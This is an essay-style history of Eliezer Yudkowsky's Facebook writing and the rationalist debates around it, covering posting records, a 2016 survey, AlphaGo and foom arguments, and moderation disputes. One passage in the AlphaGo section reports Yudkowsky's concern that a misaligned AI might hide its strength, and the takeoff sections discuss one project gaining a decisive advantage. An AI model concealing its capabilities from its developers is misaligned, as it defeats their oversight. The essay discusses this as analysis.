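# Eliezer Yudkowsky's Facebook writing and the rationalist discussion around it, about 2013 to 2020

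## From LessWrong to Facebook

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on the safety of advanced AI, and founded LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and AI. From about 2013 to about 2020, he did much of his informal public writing on his Facebook page. Old Facebook posts are hard to search, and some of what he wrote there is now easiest to find in copies on other sites.

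On his personal website, Yudkowsky introduces himself as two people, one who writes about human rationality and another who is concerned with artificial intelligence. The two careers have a common history. MIRI was founded in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. Around 2001, Yudkowsky also ran a mailing list called SL4. According to Deku-shrub's *History of Less Wrong*, a page on the LessWrong wiki, he was often frustrated that people he argued with there could not reason in ways he thought obvious. He stopped posting much to do AI safety research, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach the reasoning skills first. He planned to return to research once there was a self-sustaining culture that could produce new researchers.

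Yudkowsky taught through several hundred essays, the Sequences, which he wrote between 2006 and 2009 on cognitive bias, probability, ethics and the nature of minds. Most of them first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog whose other main contributor was the economist Robin Hanson. *Rat Traps*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk on rationalist writing as a literary genre, traces the genre to that blog's comment section. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts to seed LessWrong, a site where anyone could write and readers voted posts and comments up or down for points called karma. The people who gathered around the site and its related blogs came to call themselves rationalists.

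### The posting record

The list *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*, by Issa Rice (riceissa), also makes it possible to date Yudkowsky's departure. It gives the date, title and score of each post outside the Sequences. The yearly counts from 2010 are as follows.

| Year | Posts | Dates within the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 17 | January to October |
| 2011 | 12 | January to August |
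| 2012 | 29 | January to December |
| 2013 | 21 | 4 January to 16 September |
| 2014 | 0 | |
| 2015 | 0 | |
| 2016 | 2 | 2 July and 1 August |
| 2017 | 7 | 2 October to 26 November |
| 2018 | 10 | April to December |

Yudkowsky kept posting to LessWrong at about the same rate until he stopped in September 2013. He wrote 29 posts in 2012, about 2.4 a month, and 21 in 2013, about 2.5 a month up to the date of the last one. That post, published on 16 September, was "Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation", on decision theory. He then posted nothing there for two years and nine months. His longest previous gap since the start of 2010 had been just under five months, from August 2011 to January 2012.

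The two posts from 2016 barely count as a return. "Zombies Redacted" is a trimmed version of an essay from 2008. The other, a short question about two puzzles in decision theory, probably came from another forum, since its web address has a different format from the rest of the list. Apart from these two, he started no new discussion on LessWrong for four years. His next run of posts began on 2 October 2017, twelve days after the open beta of LessWrong 2.0, the new version of the site.

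The list is also incomplete. It leaves out the Sequences, all of Yudkowsky's comments, and everything after December 2018. It also omits at least one post from the months of his return. The *Timeline of the rationality community* records that the first instalment of his book *Inadequate Equilibria* went up on LessWrong on 28 October 2017, and riceissa presumably left it out because it was part of a sequence. The count of 17 posts from October 2017 to December 2018 is therefore too low. The missing comments matter more for the start of the period, because he could have stopped posting and still argued under other people's posts. The LessWrong dates show when each text appeared there, but he may have first published it earlier and elsewhere.

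A gap on one site also does not establish that Yudkowsky had moved to another. The best dated evidence of a move is a transcript, Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), in which Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues discuss plans with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of that grant-making organisation. Asked who was doing what, Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a number of open problems in Friendly AI quickly, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft". Friendly AI was his older term for an AI whose goals are good for people. It is closely related to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

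On 6 June 2013 Yudkowsky posted "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)" on LessWrong, as part of a series called "Open Problems in Friendly AI". By late October, six weeks after his last LessWrong post, he was considering Facebook for the same kind of material. He stated only an intention, qualified with a "maybe", and he may well have posted on Facebook earlier. But the remark fits the posting record closely enough to date the start of the period to the autumn of 2013 with some confidence.

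### The wider dispersal

Yudkowsky was one of many who left LessWrong. Deku-shrub dated the departure of many core members to around 2013 and gave mostly practical causes. The San Francisco Bay Area community had grown, so people who had once met online now met in person. MIRI had enough supporters that Yudkowsky could work on AI research instead of community-building. The Center for Applied Rationality, a sister organisation that runs workshops, was developing its techniques mostly offline. Prominent writers wanted their own blogs, where they did not have to consider whether a subject was within LessWrong's scope.

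An earlier version of the same wiki page dated Yudkowsky's withdrawal to between June and October 2013 and attributed everyone else's departure to his and that of some other established contributors. Editors later replaced that passage, and the dates support the change. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who was among LessWrong's best-known writers, published the first post on his blog Slate Star Codex on 13 February 2013, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. Yudkowsky kept posting to LessWrong for seven months after that. He did not start the movement away from the site, though his departure probably sped it up.

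The practical causes also only partly explain Yudkowsky's own move to Facebook. Giving up community building to do research might explain why he would write less in public, but he kept writing and changed the venue. His wish for a page where he could easily block people, which a participant mentions in the LessWrong thread *Facebook the rodents and the common knowledge machine*, better explains that change.

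The others scattered. Slate Star Codex became the largest gathering place, with long comment threads. A sizeable group settled on the blogging site Tumblr. Nate Soares, later MIRI's executive director, wrote at Minding Our Way, and Ozy Frantz at Thing of Things. People whose main interest was effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, had the Effective Altruism Forum. Rationalists came to call all these blogs, pages and groups the diaspora. LessWrong stayed open but became less active. According to Deku-shrub's page, it peaked from 2011 to 2013, with more than 15,000 page views a day at the highest point, and was at its lowest in 2016 and 2017.

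Those who had dispersed did not find it easy to move again as a group. In April 2017, Particular Virtue (2017) described a failed attempt to move the rationalists on Tumblr to another social network, Diaspora. The blogger still thought that a compelling enough alternative could draw people away more easily than most expect. The blogger also thought that people stay on a network more because it is good than because switching is hard, and that the blog's readers tended to underrate the first reason and overrate the second.

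"Rationalist Tumblr" was by then a familiar phrase, and the community's 2016 survey listed it and "Rationalist Facebook" as answer options. Both names referred to places where rationalists talked. "Facebook rationalism", which would suggest a school of thought, appears to be only a later description, and there is no sign that anyone at the time used it for themselves or for what they were doing.

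### The 2016 survey

That survey is the closest thing to a census of the dispersed community. LessWrong users had run earlier surveys, but ingres (2016), who organised this one, aimed it at the diaspora as well as the site. It received 3,083 responses, more than twice as many as the previous survey, and ingres thought this total was consistent with the idea that the community had migrated more than it had shrunk.

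It is consistent with that, but it is also what one would expect from a survey that reached a wider audience. The 2016 survey was open to readers of Slate Star Codex and a dozen other blogs, and the answers suggest that many respondents had never belonged to LessWrong. The share who had ever written a post or comment there fell from nearly half in the 2014 survey to about a third in 2016. More than half of the 2016 respondents had never registered an account, and one in ten had not heard of the Sequences before taking the survey. People who had never joined the site can hardly have migrated from it, though some may have read it silently for years.

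A smaller number in the same data is better evidence of migration. About 310 respondents had posted on LessWrong at some time but not within the past year, while 332 had posted within the past year. So nearly half of the contributors who answered had stopped posting there but were still close enough to the community to fill in a long questionnaire about it. This share does not depend on the total number of respondents. It does not show how many others had left the community altogether, since people who have lost interest in a community seldom answer its surveys.

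Facebook appears in the survey results in two ways, which give rather different pictures. About 1,950 respondents answered a question about which communities they were active in. Of these, 832 named Slate Star Codex, 353 LessWrong and 350 Rationalist Tumblr. Only 150, or about 8%, named Rationalist Facebook, while 171 named the LessWrong Facebook group and 59 named Twitter. By this measure Facebook was a small part of the diaspora. The published analysis added a one-line note that Yudkowsky currently lived there.

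Respondents also reported which blogs they read, from a list that included Yudkowsky's Facebook page. Among the people this survey reached in the spring of 2016, the page had more regular readers (325, or 18.6% of those who answered) than LessWrong, the forum he had founded (239, or 13.4%). LessWrong was ahead when occasional readers were included, with 881 people reading it at least sometimes, compared with 641 for the page. Slate Star Codex was far ahead of both, with 1,137 regular readers.

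The answers to the two questions suggest that the page had many more readers than participants. More than twice as many people read it regularly as considered themselves active on Rationalist Facebook. Among respondents, 251 had never heard of the page, while only 14 had never heard of LessWrong. A newcomer who found the community through Slate Star Codex could be heavily involved in it without knowing that its founder was writing on Facebook.

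### From Facebook to Twitter

The end of the period is much less distinct than its beginning. The period continued after Yudkowsky returned to the LessWrong front page in October 2017. In *Facebook the rodents and the common knowledge machine*, a discussion from after the launch of LessWrong 2.0, one commenter wondered why he had "for some years now" been blogging on Facebook when he could have had a blog and linked to it from there, and nobody in the exchange objected that he had stopped.

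Yudkowsky later seems to have moved from Facebook to Twitter. Another LessWrong user, writing after the site's team had made changes in the hope of luring him back, thought he was by then spending more time on Twitter than on Facebook, and that his tweets drew even less real discussion. After Twitter became X, someone asked on LessWrong why some rationality-adjacent people posted a significant amount of content only there, and gave Yudkowsky as the most obvious example, since he was much more active on Twitter than on LessWrong. That question doesn't compare Twitter with Facebook, though, and the earlier remark is one reader's impression.

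Identifying the year of the change would require a dated count of his posts on both sites. Without one, "about 2020" is a convenient end date, much less certain than the start date of autumn 2013. He very likely posted on both sites for some time.

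## The AI essays, the debates and the fiction

At least two of Yudkowsky's essays on AI first appeared on Facebook, and both used evidence from the board game Go. The earlier one was about a March 2016 match between Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind. AlphaGo won four games to one (Fortune, 2016). Yudkowsky wrote his comments after the second game and posted them while AlphaGo was winning the third. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, republished them on 15 March as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) and gave his Facebook page as the original source. Robin Hanson, who discussed the post with Yudkowsky on Facebook, also said it appeared there.

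### The match against Lee Sedol

Some professional players who had analysed the first two games thought that Lee was doing well until AlphaGo pulled ahead later on. Yudkowsky suspected that the games had never been even. AlphaGo chose the moves that gave it the highest probability of winning, regardless of margin, so it had no reason to build the visible lead in territory that a human player wants as insurance. Lee's chances could have been shrinking steadily through small errors that no human could see.

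He made the rest of the post conditional on this reading, which he expected stronger Go programs to confirm or refute within a few years. If it was right, the match illustrated several ideas from his work on alignment. One was that a system may reach its goal without the features people associate with success. Human players pursue territory in order to win, but AlphaGo's objective did not include territory, and its best route to a win lacked the early lead those players expected.

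Another idea, which he called instrumental efficiency, concerns what an observer can conclude about a much stronger player. Someone who thinks X is the best move and then sees AlphaGo play Y should conclude that X is worse or Y better than it looked. AlphaGo does not play perfectly, but a human cannot tell where it goes wrong. Yudkowsky compared spotting one of its mistakes to spotting an exploitable pattern in share prices by eye. He applied the same reasoning to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He advised people to predict its actions by imagining a time machine that always outputs the action leading to the most paperclips, rather than by crediting it with a psychology.

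A stronger player's moves can also be hard to understand after the fact. Yudkowsky imagined people in the 11th century looking for ways to cool a house. Given enough computing power, they might come across the diagram of an air conditioner but would reject it, because they did not know how pressure and heat are related. Similarly, professional Go players could see AlphaGo's moves and still not understand why they were good. He expected the effect to be much larger in the real world, where nobody knows all the rules.

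He was more careful about the lesson for AI risk. AlphaGo had seemed no stronger than Lee until it won, and an AI whose goals differed from its programmers' might have a reason to hide its strength. He called the resemblance accidental, because AlphaGo had trained against itself and probably had no model of human opponents. He had raised the underlying worry before, in the 2013 strategy conversation published by Open Philanthropy, where he argued that 10,000 successful trials in simulation are weak evidence about the first trial in the real world because the conditions differ.

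Then Lee won the fourth game. In a note added to the republished text, Yudkowsky wrote that the loss had surprised him and "at least partially invalidated" the post. He said the close-looking games might have been a quirk of AlphaGo's search method rather than a sign of play beyond human understanding. He now described AlphaGo as probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that some of its moves only looked stupid and a few really were. He also thought that what he called the Kasparov window might be wider than he had supposed. In this window, a machine is superhuman in some respects but still flawed enough for a person to learn its weaknesses and sometimes beat it.

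The loss did the most damage to the claim about efficiency. Anyone who followed Yudkowsky's rule during the fourth game would have explained away bad moves. He kept the rule for chess, where programs had been too strong for humans to beat for years. One critic replied that talk of bugs was an evasion, and that AlphaGo was only somewhat better than Lee and used a kind of algorithm that plays poorly from a losing position. Five games were too few to decide between these descriptions.

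The final score did fit one of his predictions. He had tweeted early in the match that he would be most surprised if either side won with only three games. DeepMind had fixed the date in advance, and he thought it unlikely that its program would happen to be at Lee's level that day. In his view, AI passes quickly through the narrow range of human ability, and in Go it had spent about a week in that range, in late January.

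### AlphaGo Zero and the foom debate

The rest of the 2016 post continued an argument with Hanson that the fourth game did not affect. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, the two had debated "foom", a very fast rise of one AI system from modest to overwhelming ability, in November and December 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single project with the right insight could leave everyone else behind, especially once its AI began to improve itself. Hanson agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world combined across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He expected AI to depend on a lot of specialised knowledge and on components that many companies would develop and trade.

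Yudkowsky argued in 2016 that DeepMind's success at Go seemed to fit his view of how AI would develop. As far as he knew, the company had not worked with any of the firms that sold Go programs, and it had used very little of the fine-tuning found in the best open-source ones. An earlier DeepMind system had learned dozens of Atari video games from pixels, without adjustments for each game. Progress had also been sudden. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had likened worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Yudkowsky joked that Mars had gone from its first human visitor to overpopulation in five months.

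AlphaGo had one obvious weakness as evidence against Hanson, because part of it had first learned to predict moves from a large database of human games. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said during the match that the company wanted to try training without human games, and guessed this might take a few months. The resulting program, AlphaGo Zero, came out in October 2017.

Yudkowsky responded with *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). MIRI's copy is dated 20 October, but Hanson, who had again replied on Facebook, dated the original post to 17 October. The LessWrong copy, from 21 October, has looser wording and marks its last two paragraphs as an addition, so it is probably closer to what Facebook readers saw. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had reposted the essay on LessWrong without his replies, and wrote a new reply.

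Yudkowsky begins his account of AlphaGo Zero with its simplicity. The earlier AlphaGo had one neural network to propose moves and another to evaluate positions, and both guided a search through possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero had a single network and no features designed by hand. It played against itself, used search to find better moves than the network alone would have chosen, and then adjusted the network towards those moves. After three days it was superhuman, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo up to that point.

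Yudkowsky also mentioned that it used four TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, which makes it sound as if the training took far less hardware than it did. A commenter on LessWrong put the number of training games at five million. That is about 19 games a second for three days, or several thousand moves a second, each with its own search. Four chips could hardly have managed this, so Yudkowsky's figure must refer to the machine on which the finished program played.

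AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any of the knowledge people had built up over centuries, and it played better than they did. Yudkowsky took this as support for a remark he had made to Hanson: "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap." It is less clear what the result implies beyond Go, because Go is unusually well suited to learning by self-play. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, every game has a clear winner, and a computer can play as many practice games as needed.

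The same commenter estimated that all the Go players in history had played about five trillion games, which would make AlphaGo Zero a million times more efficient than human civilisation. Others with experience of Go and similar games objected that strong players learn mostly from analysis and solving problems, so counting games means little. The commenter assumed that one player plays about 44,000 games in a lifetime. AlphaGo Zero needed more than a hundred times that many, so it apparently learned less from each game than a person does, though it learned in much less time.

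**Humans and chimpanzees.** Yudkowsky had long cited the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a case where better architecture, the basic design of a mind, made an enormous difference. Hanson considered it a one-time gain from the ability to accumulate knowledge through culture. AlphaGo Zero has no direct bearing on this disagreement. Peter McCluskey, commenting on LessWrong, had moved towards Hanson's view after reading Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*. According to McCluskey's summary, three-year-old children do slightly worse than chimpanzees of the same age on most parts of IQ-like tests and do better only at social learning. But human brains mature slowly, so a difference in general intelligence might not show by the age of three.

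Within two years, Go programs went from never having seriously threatened a professional to far surpassing all of them. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had extrapolated from their past progress and thought they might beat the world champion in about a decade. DeepMind had done this without an AI that improved itself, so Yudkowsky concluded that something resembling foom did not require self-improvement. He thought others could not simply copy the result because Google had chips they lacked, DeepMind had unusual expertise, or both. But chips and concentrated expertise are advantages of a large, rich company, so they give less support to the idea of a small project winning through a single insight.

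Hanson praised AlphaGo Zero but denied that it had much bearing on the dispute. He saw it as another of the simple, general tools that computer science had long produced, which beat humans at particular tasks such as sorting lists. Most useful software, he argued, consists of complicated combinations of such tools, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. He claimed that finding another simple tool, or even the last one, would not let its owner outgrow the world, but he had never claimed that all of them had already been found. He thought progress averaged over all fields had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries.

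Some readers objected that the result must count at least a little in Yudkowsky's favour. Hanson compared the result to a big terror attack. Such an attack is weak evidence that terrorism is getting worse, but each day without one is weak evidence that it isn't, and over a long period the two may cancel out. This is a reasonable way to treat one striking result, but only if such results stay rare.

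In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, a close relative of AlphaGo Zero, had beaten the leading chess program Stockfish after a day of training. One LessWrong commenter, gjm, calculated that AlphaZero's much greater computing power might account for the whole margin. Daniel Kokotajlo reread Yudkowsky's essay about three years after it came out and thought that much of it applied to OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both had a simple, standard design, and GPT-3 was substantially better mainly because it was bigger. It could attempt many tasks without special training for each, although specialised systems still beat it at many of them.

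This is close to the evidence that one reader sympathetic to Hanson asked for in 2017, namely AI systems that keep gaining ability without becoming more complex. Hanson told AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, that big, "lumpy" innovations could change his view of intelligence (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*). Yudkowsky has turned out to be mostly right about the power of simple, general methods, and Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks far too long.

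The premise about human knowledge has held up less well. Language models learn mainly from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated culture that AlphaGo Zero could discard. A LessWrong commenter had pointed out in 2017 that any general AI would have to learn most of what it knew from people. Language models are also strong evidence against the assumption that AI could not absorb such knowledge quickly. Yudkowsky had partly prepared for this. He suggested that Hanson might fall back on that assumption, and he wanted it written down so that people could watch for evidence against it.

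Yudkowsky's claim about the lead of one laboratory is the weakest. A year after his first comment, Kokotajlo judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else before others surpassed it. That is a long lead in a competitive industry, but it is far short of an advantage over the rest of the world. Yudkowsky also admitted that he had lost money betting against progress as fast as AlphaGo's, explaining that "reality held a more extreme position than I did". That explanation assumes that the possibilities lie on a single line running from Hanson's view to his. If the progress came mainly from computing power and data, it counts against parts of both views.

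The evidence from 2025 and 2026 that AI is speeding up AI research bears on the part of Yudkowsky's case that Go could not test. AI systems now do a growing share of programming and research at the leading laboratories, so the loop he described in 2008, in which AI helps to build better AI, has at least begun. But Hanson asked whether one project would leave the others behind. The *List of disagreements in AI safety* quotes an argument that steady improvement in self-improvement "doesn't give a local team a strong advantage". So far, several laboratories have had similar tools at about the same time and have stayed fairly close together. It would be evidence for foom if one laboratory's lead kept widening because its AI sped up its research more than its rivals' AI did. The present pattern fits a fast but shared acceleration better, though it does not rule out a sudden break later.

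### Christiano and the speed of takeoff

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the case for that kind of acceleration in 2018. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side, although Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He and Yudkowsky had discussed AI often enough for Issa Rice to compile a *List of discussions between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano* (2018). None of those discussions is confirmed to have taken place on Facebook. The nearest documented case is a short Facebook post, which also appeared on LessWrong, in which Christiano summarised his argument against a fast takeoff.

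Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. That would still be extremely fast by today's standards. His main argument was that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse general AI would have almost as much impact. Weaker systems should therefore transform the world before the most powerful ones arrive. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception.

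He thought the best argument on the other side was Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees, but he found it weak. Evolution had never selected chimpanzees for making scientific progress, so they show little about how useful a slightly weaker AI would be when its developers are trying to make it useful. He argued similarly about self-improvement, saying that better technology already raises productivity, which pays for still better technology, so growth can speed up without any new step. An AI that improves itself would be one more part of this process, and a weaker AI would already have been doing the same thing more slowly.

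Yudkowsky thought the important step was to a mind general enough to work on its own design. An AI just short of that point might be of little use for such work, and one just past it might improve very quickly. On his view, the world could therefore look much like 2018 until one project suddenly gained a decisive advantage. Christiano expected the world to be in upheaval by the time the most powerful AI arrived. Go is an imperfect test of the two views. Progress in Go was sudden, which looks bad for gradualism, but Christiano's argument relies on many developers working hard on whatever is useful, and few people stood to make money from a better Go program.

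The informal setting made it easy to put an argument forward, but getting an answer from the other side was harder. Christiano wrote partly to draw out the case for fast takeoff, which he did not feel he understood, and a few paragraphs were enough to start a long discussion on LessWrong. Yudkowsky's first remarks on a related piece by Katja Grace of AI Impacts were on Twitter, and someone copied them to LessWrong so that people could link to them. Grace responded to a related point on Facebook. One participant explained that MIRI's researchers still disagreed with Christiano but had not found time for a full reply. Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay point by point only in September 2021, in a chat whose transcript later appeared on LessWrong. The delay was partly because the researchers had other work and complicated views to explain. For more than three years, anyone following the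 disagreement had to piece it together from several sites.

### The fiction

Facebook seems to have mattered much less for Yudkowsky's fiction. His best-known story, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, came out in instalments on the site FanFiction from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015, so its last year and a half fell within the Facebook period. Its Harry, raised by a scientist, tries to investigate magic by experiment. The story also brought MIRI money. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across the organisation, and four named the story. It is unconfirmed whether "Masculine Mongoose" and the invented world of dath ilan first appeared on Facebook.

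## Discussion on a page its author controls

In 2013, Yudkowsky explained in the comments on *Engaging Intellectual Elites at Less Wrong* why he was increasingly posting his thoughts to Facebook. If he disliked a comment there, he wrote, "I click 'x' on it, and then it's gone without a trace". Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, had asked in the post which changes to the site's software might draw more accomplished thinkers into its discussions. Yudkowsky argued that such people can get good conversation from mailing lists or friends, so they have no need to put up with the bad comments on a public forum.

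Yudkowsky expected that many academics, if given a delete button, would not use it because of scruples about censorship, so he thought someone else should be able to remove comments for them. He was also wondering about a less democratic karma system, mainly as a possible successor to Wikipedia or peer review, with LessWrong as one place to test it. He wrote that people stay on a site if it is pleasant in the short term and keeps improving their lives in the long term, and that Facebook was only pleasant.

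In the later LessWrong thread about Facebook, rodents and common knowledge, a participant linked to a comment in which Yudkowsky had explained his move, very probably the one from LessWrong to Facebook. Other accounts are second-hand. One LessWrong user vaguely remembered him saying that the forum dragged him into endless arguments with people trying to score points, whereas on Facebook he could block them. Another wrote that he occasionally banned people from his page and from the LessWrong Facebook group for very poor posts. Someone in the same discussion suggested that a ban on LessWrong itself would have brought him heavy criticism. If that is right, he could already remove people from the forum he had founded, but on Facebook he could ban them without a public quarrel. Having the discussion there also kept his decisions away from a site with ties to his employer, MIRI, on which a controversial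 ban could reflect.

### How a wall differed from the forum

A wall is a Facebook user's own page, where the owner can delete any comment and block any commenter. Most people see wall posts in their News Feed, where Facebook's software mixes them with advertisements and posts from relatives and old classmates, and may not show them to all of the author's followers. The author can also restrict a post to friends or to a chosen list of them. LessWrong posts were public, and anyone with an account could comment.

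LessWrong's readers could vote a comment down until the site hid it by default, though anyone could still open it. Facebook had no downvote, and a wall's owner could not collapse a weak comment or display house rules beneath it. One LessWrong user complained of having to get past a dozen comments like "Nice! Great idea!" to find the real conversation on Facebook, and of acquaintances who joined advanced arguments with personal attacks. The same user thought LessWrong had the opposite fault, because people there felt they needed something impressive to say before commenting, but preferred that to Facebook's problem.

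A reader who followed Yudkowsky on both Facebook and LessWrong told him in 2013 that LessWrong's comments were better, even though he had presumably already deleted the worst ones from his Facebook page. The reader suggested that the two of them might see this differently because votes help readers find the best comments and skip the rest, but are of little use to an author who reads every reply. Deleting a comment ends the argument underneath it, and blocking the commenter prevents the next one, though the author still has to read the comment first.

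Facebook was also a poor archive. One user described a friend who had searched for one of the user's old posts to show somebody and had given up. To deal with this problem, the blogger Jeff Kaufman had his blog display the Facebook comments on his posts. Others were unsure whether it was legal to copy people's words without their consent. Most LessWrong posts also got only a week or two of attention before newer ones pushed them down the page, but readers could still link to them years later.

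Some people found that the look of the page helped them write. A commenter in the thread about rodents said that the small text box, small plain type and general clutter led readers to see a post as low effort and judge it accordingly. The commenter wrote things on Facebook that they would not have written otherwise. Said Achmiz, a frequent critic of Facebook on LessWrong, suspected that people had invented this explanation afterwards, and added that a blog could copy the look. But the blogger at Particular Virtue had made much the same observation in *On Social Spaces* (2017), which began as a Facebook comment. "Publish is a scary word", the blogger wrote, while typing in a small box and pressing Enter is easy. Both writers were describing their own experience. Yudkowsky's 2013 comment did not mention the look of the page.

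### Four claims in favour of the wall

Yudkowsky's comment was a few paragraphs long and left much of the reasoning implicit. The full case for a page like his, as he and later commenters made it, depends on four claims:

1. Hostile or tiresome comments make a good writer write less.
2. A forum with votes can reward such comments.
3. A writer who can remove them will write more.
4. The extra writing is worth more than the criticism lost.

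Achmiz answered the claim about hostile comments by pointing to Yudkowsky's own history. From 2007 to 2009, while Yudkowsky was writing the Sequences, commenters on Overcoming Bias criticised him more harshly than LessWrong 2.0 would later allow. The comments stayed up, and he answered many of them and kept writing. This is good evidence that he could once write a great deal under attack. It is weaker evidence about 2013, because patience can run out and because the complaint people attributed to him was mainly about tedium, which polite commenters can also cause.

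Writers also had reasons to stay away that a delete button would not address, such as expecting few serious readers. In the 2013 thread, leplen, who wrote academic papers for a living, described working through a 300-page textbook for a LessWrong post that perhaps a hundred people would read and almost nobody would take seriously. Another user replied that a hundred was far too low.

Yudkowsky seems to have changed his mind about voting. In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, an essay from LessWrong's first year, he argued that online communities die because their moderators wait too long to act. Since LessWrong had karma, he asked its readers to moderate it themselves by downvoting poor comments, even if they worried that they merely disagreed with them. By 2013 he wanted something less democratic. Some years later, an author whose post had set off a long dispute complained that people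 got upvotes for any kind of dissent, technical language, evidence whether or not it was relevant, and cheering the right side.

ShardPhoenix, replying to Yudkowsky in 2013, accepted that voters can follow the crowd but thought moderators were worse. In this user's experience, heavily moderated forums suffered from bias, cliques and abuse of power, whereas karma spread power among many people, so one corrupt voter did little harm. When another user pressed for a reason, ShardPhoenix could offer only personal observation. A stronger argument is that readers can open a downvoted comment and judge for themselves whether the crowd was wrong, but they cannot tell when a comment has been deleted from a Facebook wall.

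Several people in the thread proposed ignore lists as a compromise, so that each user could hide commenters they disliked while everyone else still saw them. One objection was that every reader would have to filter out the same trolls separately. Ignore lists would also have given Yudkowsky only part of what he wanted, since a bad comment he no longer saw could still take over the discussion of his post.

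It is hard to test whether control made him write more. His move suggests that he preferred Facebook, but it doesn't show that he wrote more overall. A count of his Facebook posts would help, but the easy format and ready audience might explain any increase. Control also helps only people who are willing to use it, and he predicted that academics would not be. LessWrong 2.0 later let authors delete comments and ban commenters under their own posts, with the options listed in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*.

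People disagreed most about whether the gains outweighed the losses. PeterBorah, a LessWrong user, valued Yudkowsky's writing more than "a culture of unfettered criticism". Achmiz replied that this was a false choice, because the writing gets worse without criticism. He thought this had already happened, and invited doubters to compare Yudkowsky's current work with his work from ten years before. Another user agreed that the typical Sequences essay was more impressive than the typical Facebook post, but thought this was because Yudkowsky had used his best ideas first and few writers can keep up the standard of their best work.

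The comparison is also unfair because the Sequences were essays for a general readership, while many of the Facebook posts were quick remarks in a format that people liked because it required little effort. Yudkowsky's control of the page did not remove all serious criticism, since Robin Hanson argued with him there about both AlphaGo essays. Achmiz's argument still points to a real risk that an author who decides which critics are tiresome will come to include some who are right. The decline Achmiz described is weak evidence of that risk because it is easy to explain in other ways.

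Achmiz criticised Facebook discussion in general more bluntly. Raemon, one of the team behind LessWrong 2.0, had said that such discussions were more enjoyable. Achmiz had read rationalist threads there on many subjects over several years, and found the rigour and the quality of the ideas low. A few had reduced his respect for prominent members of the community. He wrote that it would be "catastrophic" if LessWrong came to resemble them. He gave no examples, and he conceded that Raemon's different impression might reflect badly on either of them. The reader who told Yudkowsky in 2013 that the comments on his Facebook page were worse than LessWrong's provides some independent support, but was talking about that page in particular.

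### Blogs or Facebook

Achmiz also objected, more practically, that even if Yudkowsky wanted Facebook's readers, he could have kept his essays on a blog and shared them on Facebook. The blog would have given him a searchable archive under his own control, and plenty of people would have set it up for free.

According to the LessWrong thread, people scrolling through Facebook comment on what they find there and don't click through to other sites. If a post is only a link, many read only the quoted extract. Commenting on a blog also required registration, because Yudkowsky wanted to be able to block people. Even when rationalists published on blogs, the substantial discussion often took place under the Facebook link.

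Achmiz replied to each of these points. Yudkowsky could paste the full text into both Facebook and the blog. He could let people log in to the blog with their Facebook accounts and block them there, or turn off the blog's comments. Because this required only some initial thought, Achmiz concluded that Yudkowsky either did not care about the advantages of a blog or had not considered the matter, and he charitably assumed the latter. His opponent found this unlikely, because Yudkowsky had already used Overcoming Bias, LessWrong, a personal site and a Tumblr blog, and so knew the alternatives.

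Achmiz was right about the essays. Pasting the full text into both places answers the objection about clicking, and a permanent copy of something like the AlphaGo pieces would have had little downside. He was less convincing about casual posts. If people write more freely because a post feels temporary, a permanent public copy takes away some of that freedom.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger, made the general case against Facebook in 2017, in two essays titled "Against Facebook". He thought the site's design worked against its users. The News Feed might never show them something important, yet friends assumed they had seen it. They had to keep checking, and if they fell behind they could hardly recover what they had missed. Posts of lasting use also became too hard to find for anyone to build on them. He wanted people to blog anything that would still matter in a week, follow other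 blogs with an RSS reader (a program that collects new posts from many sites), use email for messages that friends needed to see, and keep Facebook for events, contact details and private messages. They could post links there to their own work, but should feel bad about it. He admitted that many who knew better stayed on Facebook because they could reach people there.

The blog post *On Social Spaces* agreed with much of this, including that extended thoughts belonged on blogs. But Mowshowitz had suggested Twitter for brief ones, and Twitter was public and easy to search. The post argued that some thoughts need a safer place before they are ready for a blog, and that Facebook's lack of a good search function was an advantage for those. To the blogger, Facebook felt like talking at a party, and it had improved several friendships.

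Mowshowitz accepted in the comments that Facebook might be "the only game in town" for casual, short-lived and private conversation. But he doubted that it was really private, since a post that goes to hundreds of people is effectively public. The blogger, who posted mostly to a chosen list of friends and worried less about strangers than about relatives and former teachers, replied that it could be private enough.

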